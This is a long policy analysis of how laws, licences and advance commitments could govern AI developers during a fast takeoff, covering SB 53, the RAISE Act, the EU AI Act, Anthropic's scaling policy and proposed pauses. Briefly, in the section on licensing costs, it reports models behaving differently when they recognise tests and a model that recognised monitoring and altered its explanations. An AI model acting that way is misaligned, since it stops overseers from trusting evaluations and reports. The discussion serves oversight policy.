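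OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their 2026 security incidents before announcing them publicly, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. They did so voluntarily in the weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine them. OpenAI faced no comparable AI regulator in Australia, and it took much longer to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. The approaching fines may explain the difference, but the cases aren't closely matched. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could not expect its part in it to stay private for long.

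California's SB 53 offers weaker evidence of early compliance. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company backed the bill, which required developers to publish safety policies and report incidents within 15 days. Anthropic already published such policies, so it would have to change relatively little, while less careful rivals might have to change more. In December 2025, about two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic published the compliance framework that SB 53 required. That is too short a lead to count as a long-term response to an expected rule.

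A company that prepares early can also waste its money. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one that dropped many safety and testing requirements, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. xAI and the Justice Department had filed lawsuits against the original law, but no court had ruled on them when the state replaced it. Companies that had waited saved the cost of compliance, and they now have less reason to expect the next deadline to hold.

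Developers seem to respond faster to a threat from officials who can act immediately. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, citing national security. Later that month it asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI started with 20 partners, according to Mail.ru's *Politico рассказало о тоске по Байдену в техногигантах США*, which relays reports by Politico and Bloomberg. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the company had to work with the administration on safety even when it disagreed.

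Companies were also reluctant to ask the White House for clearer rules, for fear of provoking export controls or other harsh measures. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called the system opaque and said officials decided almost by feel. The threat of harsh measures can make a company obey a specific request within days, but it is less likely to produce lasting precautions, because the company doesn't know which ones would satisfy the government.

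### Lobbying over state laws

Much of the industry's lobbying has sought federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The next month, supporters of faster AI development launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment company Andreessen Horowitz were among its main backers.

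Leading the Future reported spending roughly $26 million in the 2026 primaries, including $8.3 million on defeating Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which wants stricter regulation, as saying that Leading the Future was trying to intimidate lawmakers. A campaign like this can prevent future bills if other legislators notice what happened to Bores.

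The industry became more cautious as voters turned against data centres. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In September, Brockman withdrew from a planned $25 million donation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Public anger therefore changed how the industry spent its money, but this doesn't show that any developer changed its research.

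Companies also have an ordinary business reason to want one national rule, because complying with many different laws is expensive, especially for small companies. According to an industry association's count, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. But a company that only wanted consistency could accept a strict national standard, so its reaction to strict bills is a better test of its motives than its support for pre-emption.

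### Why did Anthropic write its own bill?

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require safety tests and outside evaluation but also override some state laws. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law".

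In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of trying to secure pre-emption while Republicans still controlled Congress. He thinks it put business interests and political risk ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, the rival House bill. He adds that a developer might sensibly want to limit emergency powers if it feared a president would abuse them.

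Anthropic had recent reasons for that fear. The Pentagon banned it in February, and in June the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA reports. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could seek such a suspension, and it would need a judge's approval. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors generally prefer predictable rules, though there is no direct evidence that this influenced the draft.

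Anthropic may also have proposed the bill partly out of sincere concern about safety. The draft follows a framework that the company published in June, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so Anthropic had developed the main ideas before the Hugging Face break-in and the election. The draft's timing fits Mowshowitz's account better than the origin of its ideas does, because if Anthropic hoped to settle pre-emption before the new Congress, it had little time left by December. The FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor now wants stricter state laws to survive.

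### When the takeoff comes before the rule

A distant rule has little influence on a company that expects the contest with its rivals to end before the rule takes effect. Amodei wrote in June 2025 that AI could fundamentally change the world "within two years", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, made a similar point about AI's pace when he objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

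Suppose a law has a 50% chance of taking effect in two years and would cost a developer $6 billion, so its expected cost is $3 billion. If the developer can prevent the law by spending $1 billion on safety now, it should do so. But if it also sees an 80% chance that the contest will be over within a year, after which the law would no longer affect it, the expected cost falls to $0.6 billion, which is less than the safety spending. In this example, the possible law no longer justifies that spending once the developer puts the chance of an early finish above two thirds.

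The date a rule takes effect can also encourage developers to rush. If a law takes effect in 24 months and skipping safety tests saves four months, a developer that expects to finish in 26 months can skip the tests and finish before the law applies. A developer that expects to finish in 12 months has much less reason to rush to beat the deadline, though it might still do so in case of delays. The incentive to rush is therefore strongest when a rule takes effect slightly before developers expect to finish.

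The prospect of future rules appears to have changed what some landowners do. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003). Owners close to colonies of an endangered woodpecker were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, apparently to avoid restrictions if the birds moved in.

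There is no comparable evidence for AI developers, who already have competitive reasons to hurry. The EU gave them another reason by allowing models released before 2 August 2025 two more years to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cutoff, so it evidently didn't think the extra time was worth rushing for. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Its backers apparently think federal rules could still matter then, although the sums are small enough that the spending could be a hedge.

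### How could a distant rule still matter?

A future rule can influence a developer now if it will apply to what the developer does today. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, but Congress can sometimes impose civil liability for past conduct. The Superfund law of 1980 made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped decades earlier. The companies hadn't expected such a law, so it couldn't deter the dumping.

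Governments sometimes backdate a tax change to the day they announced it, so that nobody gains by rushing a deal through before the vote. Congress could similarly announce that future licences for AI developers will depend on their safety tests and records from that day on. Developers would then have a reason to keep testing while they waited for the law, provided they believed Congress would pass it.

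Personal liability could deter executives even if their company couldn't pay for a disaster, since they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill would cover conduct during a takeoff only if Congress passed it beforehand. It would also deter executives less if they expected a presidential pardon, which can cover federal crimes but not state ones.

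Retroactive rules and prison sentences require a government that can still enforce the law after a takeoff. During the Cold War, nuclear powers built bunkers and missile submarines so that an enemy would expect retaliation even after destroying their capitals. Governments could similarly prepare for a takeoff by keeping their own access to the most capable models and storing copies of developers' records where the developers couldn't alter them. Developers would have to know about these preparations to be influenced by them, because an executive who thinks the courts will be powerless in a year has little reason to fear a trial in three years.

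## Does a licence required before release bind when the jump happens inside the company?

A developer can disregard a future law if it expects to finish before the law takes effect, but a licence requirement already in force applies from the first day of a takeoff. Such a requirement makes an activity illegal until a regulator permits it. The company submits evidence that it meets a published standard. The regulator can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions, and can withdraw the licence if the company breaks them. Drug makers and nuclear operators work under systems like this.

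A licence requirement doesn't depend on an earlier accident, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A victim who sues, or a government that asks a judge to stop a model, has to prove their case, so unclear evidence usually favours the developer. A developer that needs a licence has to wait while the evidence is unclear. This is a large advantage in a fast takeoff, when the evidence will probably be unclear until it is too late.

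A licence restrains only the activity it covers. Legislators could require approval for an AI model at four points, including before the developer uses it inside the company (internal deployment).

| When approval applies | What the developer needs approval to do | Main weakness in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Start a large training run | Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet |
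| Before internal deployment | Use a finished model for its own work | Outsiders can't easily see when this use begins |
| Before public release | Give customers access | The model may already have helped build its successors |
| Continuously | Keep operating, with inspectors or auditors on site | Inspectors need full access and the power to stop work |

### Why a release licence comes too late

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the most important models work on the developer's own research before any release. A company could build several generations, each better at research than the last, without releasing any of them. It would never have to apply for a release licence and would break no rule.

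The public version of a model can also differ from the one the company uses internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often run internal "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change company code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. A regulator who tested only the public version could find it safe and learn little about the risks of the internal one.

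A release licence would still help prevent misuse by customers, and it would have more influence in a slower takeoff. A developer with enormous computing bills can't go years without selling anything, so a regulator could demand information about its internal research in return for permission to release a model, but lost sales would hardly matter over eight weeks.

Two prominent bills in Congress nevertheless apply mainly at release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill defines "deploy" as giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to a model. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could breach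 its duty to take part in the testing programme by running a highly capable system internally for years, without anyone finding out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. But under the act, licensed private verifiers would monitor developers continuously and report to the government at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, which would again put the burden of proof on the government.

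### What do existing laws require inside the company?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are not licensing laws. They make large developers disclose what they do, and their rules for internal use are almost identical. Kwon and Casper identify these duties:

- The developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
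- It must review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- It must send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every quarter.
- It must report critical safety incidents and state whether they involved internal use. New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days, but both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

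California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*.

Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how long the company has used a model, how many copies it runs or how much it relies on the results. The quarterly summaries are also too infrequent for a fast takeoff. An eight-week takeoff that began at a random time would have a better than one-in-three chance of falling entirely between two summaries. If a summary were due during the takeoff, the state would receive the company's own conclusions without the test results behind them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the same criticism, that nobody verifies what the companies report.

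New York requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services, so the state will know which companies to ask but not which models they are using. California has no register, but it protects employees who report dangers if their job involves managing the risk of serious incidents. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Illinois' SB 315 shares its core priorities with both laws.

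The EU AI Act may go further, but whether it applies to internal use depends on untested interpretations. The act covers an AI system that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use", which Kwon and Casper think can include internal deployment. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they think a company that uses AI to develop commercial models shouldn't qualify. The rules for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market. A recital, an explanatory passage in the act, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A court might accept this argument for a model used in a Paris office, but it would be harder to apply to one used only in California.

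Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must give the regulator a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. For an internal model, the regulator mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

The code requires an updated assessment when a model's capabilities change "materially", and the American laws let developers set their own criteria for new disclosures. Under both, the developer decides which changes count. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March the system could be much more capable, even though the company considered each adjustment too small to report.

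### How far behind would a 90-day review fall?

We can test a review period using dates from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR listed three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. In the table, we assume that each run finished in the middle of its period and that a 90-day review began the same day.

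| Model | Training finished | Review ends | Newer models on METR's list by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 15 July | 13 October | 2 |
| Model 3 | 31 August | 29 November | 1 |
| Model 4 | 30 September | 29 December | None listed |

Anthropic would have had two newer models by the time the regulator finished reviewing Model 2, though this depends on the exact dates. If Model 2 was finished on 1 July, its review would have ended on 29 September, perhaps before Model 4 or even Model 3 was ready. If it was finished on 31 July, both newer models would almost certainly have existed by the end of the review. METR's list ends in October, so there may be models newer than Model 4 by late December.

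Something similar has already happened with a voluntary review. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its assessment of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked how much AI could speed up research before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) notes that its findings apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

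The effect of a slow review depends on what the company is allowed to do while it waits. If Anthropic could have used Model 2 in its research during the 90 days, the model would no longer have mattered much by the time the regulator finished its careful review. If Anthropic had been required to keep Model 2 out of its research until 13 October, it would have had to build Models 3 and 4 without Model 2's help or finish them later.

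The delay might have been small at first. Anthropic's staff would still have had their older models, and large training runs can take three months or more, so Model 3's training may well have begun before Model 2 was finished. A hold would have delayed later models more, because their design depended more on what Model 2 could do.

### Making a model wait before it does research

Anthropic's chief executive now wants a legal hold of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for a law that would apply only to the leading developers. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Gupta reports in *Anthropic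 CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose an eight-week takeoff consists of four models, each built in two weeks with help from the one before. A compulsory wait between models would apply three times.

| Wait before each model can help | Length of the takeoff |
|---|---|
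| None | 8 weeks |
| 14 days | 14 weeks |
| 60 days | 34 weeks |
| 90 days | 47 weeks |

Anthropic says it has adopted the 14-day wait voluntarily. The 60-day wait would lengthen the takeoff more than fourfold, which would give a government time to make several quick decisions, though probably not to pass a new national law. These figures assume that research stops completely during each wait. People and older models would continue to make progress, so the waits would lengthen the takeoff by less than this.

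A developer might also avoid the wait by improving one model in many small steps, none of which made it "much more capable". The exemption for safety work is another problem, because some of that work, such as better methods for getting a model to follow instructions, could make the model both safer and more useful for research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that under the voluntary rule Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety, and that no outsider can check whether it waits.

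Amodei's principles are much closer to a licensing system than the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. According to CNA, the government could stop a model under that draft only if the model posed an imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. Amodei would now let regulators block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. His principles don't define unacceptable risk.

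### Who would check, and against what standard?

The SAFE AI Act outline from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer also appears to cover internal use. Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the government would assign testers to check models before release or broad internal use. This improves on systems that let companies choose their own testers, because a developer couldn't pick a lenient one. In the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy says companies should have to show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use".

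The final text will have to define "broad". If the definition depends on how many employees have access, it could miss the most dangerous case, in which ten researchers direct a million copies of a model. The number of copies, or the share of the company's chips that the model uses for research, would be a better measure. A regulator could also measure computing power more easily than judge how much the company relies on a model.

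Kornbluh describes a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly for technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies to set AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards each one requires. These would resemble biosafety levels, which determine the precautions a laboratory takes with a dangerous virus. A laboratory needs those precautions even if it never sells anything, so hazard levels could suit internal deployment better than product-safety rules do. But somebody would have to test each new model early to find out which level applied.

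A model may move from an experiment into everyday use so gradually that there is no clear moment for a check. Inspectors already inside the company could notice the change. Kwon and Casper cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work at nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data. Chan and colleagues suggest embedding auditors or supervisors in some AI companies, and compare this to the federal agency that supervises national banks. According to Kornbluh, an expert report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposes that state-licensed auditors oversee the largest developers continuously.

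Chan and colleagues also list what companies should report. To detect the start of an intelligence explosion, a government would need to know what share of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. It would also need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, because this would improve estimates of whether progress will accelerate or fade. Companies would also report incidents involving internal models and how they decide to use those models more widely.

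Inspectors can secure access more easily when a licence requires it than when a company grants it voluntarily. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data during METR's work there, and that METR described its supply of information as "relatively narrow". A licensed developer that refused an inspector could lose its permission to operate.

The inspector would need not only information but also the power to suspend a particular use of a model while a regulator considered the case. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* distinguishes "visibility" bills from "control" bills, and warns that under a visibility bill a developer can fail an audit and release the model anyway. In an eight-week takeoff, an inspector who could only write a report would depend on someone else to act on it in time.

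### Could a licence apply before training?

Requiring approval before training has the advantage that large training runs need many chips, which are hard to hide. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers models whose training uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. ARI proposes the same threshold for companies that spend at least $100 million a year, so that the rules apply only to a few rich companies.

A fixed threshold would become less useful during a software-driven takeoff, because better software lets a company reach the same capability with fewer calculations. Suppose each doubling of software quality halves the computing power a given capability requires. After the eight and a half doublings in Chan and colleagues' worked example, a model that once needed 10²⁶ calculations would need about 360 times fewer. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but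 Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update. A company might also improve an existing model repeatedly without starting another large training run.

The regulator would have no finished model to test at this stage either. It could check the company's security, the results from the previous generation and the plans for monitoring the model. These checks would be useful, but they couldn't reveal an ability that nobody expected.

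### What would licensing cost?

The weakest part of any licence may be the test. The Washington Examiner column argues for private verifiers on the grounds that adequate tests don't exist yet and experts can't say when they have tested a system enough to call it safe. An Anthropic paper published on 13 November argued that single-question tests may not show how a model behaves in a long conversation, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that when OpenAI studied whether GPT-6 Astra could evade oversight, the model began to recognise the monitoring and altered its explanations.

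Putting the burden of proof on the developer doesn't solve this. If no test can show that a model is safe, a strict regulator would have to refuse every application, which amounts to a ban. A lenient regulator would approve models on poor evidence, and the licence might give people false confidence. A sensible compromise is to base approval partly on precautions that inspectors can verify. It is easier to check that a company keeps secure records and runs its automated research on an isolated network than to prove that a model will never try to escape.

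A regulator also needs enough staff to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposal for compulsory government evaluation before release. Under the proposal, evaluators couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. A staff shortage would therefore lead to automatic approval. Under a real licence, a shortage would delay the release instead, because the developer would have to wait for an answer.

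Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. A draft federal bill would raise the centre's annual funding to $100 million, according to LawAI. More money would help the centre test several models at once, but some tests would still take weeks.

The companies might also gain too much influence over the people who check them. Anthropic's October draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that wanted to keep a client could still have a reason to be lenient. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital civil liberties group, co-wrote a September paper that warns about this kind of capture and about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competition.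 Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she doubts outside testers alone can change what companies do.

Thresholds would spare small companies, but a challenger would face the full cost of a licence just as it became able to compete with the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic, which support new rules, are also under pressure from cheaper rivals. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the industry's safety concerns are genuine but that commercial interests matter too. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also abuse licensing to slow research at every company except a favourite.

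A national licence can't bind developers abroad. Tom's Hardware notes that many of the open models that trail the leading closed ones by about four months are Chinese. Suppose an American developer had to wait 60 days between models, so that its takeoff took 34 weeks. A foreign rival that started 18 weeks later, had enough chips and faced no waits could complete an eight-week takeoff in week 26, two months before the American company.

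Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Diario TI reports that Amodei would combine licensing with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. If those measures kept the foreign rival more than 26 weeks behind, the American company in this example could complete all three waits and still finish first.

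## Which commitments made in advance hold when they are needed?

A regulator with a licensing system still has to decide each case, and a careful decision can take longer than a fast takeoff allows. With a trigger commitment, people decide in advance what to do if a specified event happens, so when it does, they only have to notice it and carry out the decision.

Deciding in advance how to respond can save a lot of time. Australia's government took 47 days to review the Medicare portal breach. Suppose that detecting a dangerous development takes three days, deciding what to do takes 47, and carrying out the decision takes two. An eight-week takeoff would leave time for one such response. If the government had decided beforehand, each response would take five days, and there would be time for eleven.

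US stock exchanges adopted a system like this after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, trading stops automatically for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020.

Some agreements may also be possible only in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of agreements to share power once AI matches human experts. One likely reason is that countries and companies will be more willing to agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead.

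### Why are promises easier to make than to keep?

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, describes the main difficulty with commitments made in advance. A government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People build anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist. They are right, because by then protecting them is the government's best option. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best when it is made is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

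Suppose a developer promises to stop work for two months if its AI becomes able to automate most research. It puts the chance of this at 10% and the cost of stopping at $5 billion, so the promise has an expected cost of $500 million. The promise may well be worth more than that in recruits, customers and goodwill among legislators. But if the AI does reach that level, stopping costs the full $5 billion, and the developer has already received most of the benefits. If breaking the promise would cost $2 billion in lost reputation, the developer saves $3 billion by breaking it.

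A fast takeoff makes the promise harder to keep, because a two-month lead would be worth far more than in an ordinary year.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest trigger commitment of this kind from a leading AI company. In the first version, from September 2023, the company sorted AI systems into safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Every version of the policy had an exception, and the exceptions grew in later versions.

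| Version | Date | When Anthropic could go ahead without the required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI project threatening imminent global catastrophe |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | If another developer had passed the same danger threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | If Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors |

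OpenAI added an exception much like the second one to its own framework in April 2025. Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for its third safety level in May 2025, about a week before it applied that level to a new model. The standard no longer had to cover theft by employees with access to the systems that run the model.

Anthropic gave several reasons for version 3.0. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. It also doubted that a single company could achieve the security that the highest levels required. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead.

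Chris Painter of METR replied that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. OpenAI and Google were already rivals when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, so a promise that gave way to competition was always unlikely to survive a race. Kaplan may be right that a pause by Anthropic alone would make the world no safer. But the government in Kydland and Prescott's example also had a good reason to build the flood defences it had said it would not build, and fewer people would believe its next such announcement.

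In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals with target dates. In February 2026 it set a goal to build an internal method for finding "jailbreaks", ways round a model's safeguards, that would match everyone in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough to check, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met. It was also much easier to keep than a promise to pause, because it didn't require losing ground to rivals.

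### What happened when Anthropic reached its threshold?

Anthropic's statement on 10 November 2026 that it had met its acceleration threshold was an early test of the new policy. Zinner explains that a doubled pace of progress meets the threshold only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. The policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. This is sensible because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished.

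Even so, recognition may have come late. If the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, as METR considers plausible, the filing came 118 days later, more than twice the length of an eight-week takeoff. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking those models hadn't crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded from her colleagues' November report that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

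Reaching the threshold also required less of Anthropic than it would have under the 2025 version of the policy, which had a similar threshold and called for, at a minimum, security strong enough to resist theft by hostile states. Under version 3.0, Anthropic plans to record all critical development work, have AI check those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. The company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

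When Anthropic filed, it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, a stage that a trigger commitment is supposed to make unnecessary. Anthropic later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but its policy didn't require this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei presented the delay as a recent decision to require a higher standard.

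### Promises that companies make together

If rivals make the same promise, each has less to lose by keeping it. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to say in them which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

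Most companies that signed the Seoul commitments kept the easier part of the promise, which was to publish a safety framework. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. The harder part, not developing or deploying a model whose risks exceed set limits, is weaker than it looks because each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has exceeded them. The Seoul text has no exception for a company whose competitors carry on, so Anthropic's 2026 policy is difficult to reconcile with it. But no body decides whether a company has broken the commitments, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

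The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a more powerful sponsor but commits companies to less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these is a promise to stop at a stated level of danger. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Kornbluh cites Seoul and the accord as examples of the industry repeatedly promising to police itself.

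A law can make a company's own promises enforceable. Under California's SB 53, large developers must follow the safety framework they publish, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. A developer can also avoid the fine by changing its framework. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change, which is more than half the length of an eight-week takeoff.

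### Rules that take effect when an agency is late

Congress can write a trigger into law, and has done so against an agency it didn't trust. In 1976 it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write the main rules on hazardous waste. The agency finished them about two years late, and only after opponents of the delay had sued.

When Congress amended the law in 1984, it added automatic restrictions that lawyers call "hammers". It divided hazardous wastes into groups and gave the EPA a deadline to set treatment standards for each, between November 1986 and May 1990. If the EPA missed the first deadline, for solvents and dioxins, burying those wastes untreated would automatically become illegal. The same would happen to any waste that still had no standard after the last deadline. If the EPA missed the 1988 or 1989 deadlines, companies could still put those wastes in landfills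 with modern protections if they certified that no practical treatment existed.

The EPA issued a rule for every group on time, the last of them on the final day. The hammers worked largely because they changed who benefited from delay. A waste company would normally be happy for the EPA to take years over a rule, but under the hammers it faced a complete ban if the agency was late.

The deadlines made the EPA act but couldn't guarantee good rules. The agency left many wastes in the middle groups without standards, so the milder default applied to them until 1990. It postponed some bans because the country had too few treatment plants, and in 1992 a court found parts of the last rule too weak.

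Kornbluh wants similar defaults for a new AI agency. Congress could, for example, ban developers from using new frontier models in their own research after a certain date unless the agency had published a safety standard by then. Developers would then want the agency to finish the standard. Congress would have to pass the law early, since even the first of the 1984 deadlines was two years away when Congress set it. A default triggered by AI's capabilities would be harder to operate than one triggered by a date, because somebody would have to determine that the capability existed.

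Legislators can go back on their promises too. In 2011 Congress set up automatic spending cuts that would take effect if it couldn't agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. It failed to agree, but it postponed the cuts by two months, let them begin in March 2013 and relaxed them that December. During a fast takeoff, however, Congress's slowness would help keep a legal commitment in force. A company's board can amend a policy in an afternoon, but to repeal a law within eight weeks, both chambers and usually the president would have to agree faster than they normally do.

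### A one-month pause, decided beforehand

Forethought, an organisation that researches the effects of advanced AI, sketches a more ambitious trigger in a note on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. The United States would commit now to pausing frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion was about to begin. During that month it would hold an international convention to draft treaties on matters such as further AI development, new weapons and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

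A panel of experts would decide when the moment had come, guided by benchmarks, investment and economic data. The right moment would be late enough for politicians to see the danger and for AI to help with the negotiations, but early enough that no country was yet far more powerful than the rest. The note's author calls it unfinished work and considers several objections.

The leading country might prefer to race ahead and take all the power. The author replies that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first, and that political leaders may fear the upheaval themselves. A leader with only a small advantage might still refuse. The United States would give up less by pausing than a single company would by pausing alone, because all American developers would stop together. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as putting the American lead over Chinese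 models at 6 to 12 months at most, several times the length of the pause.

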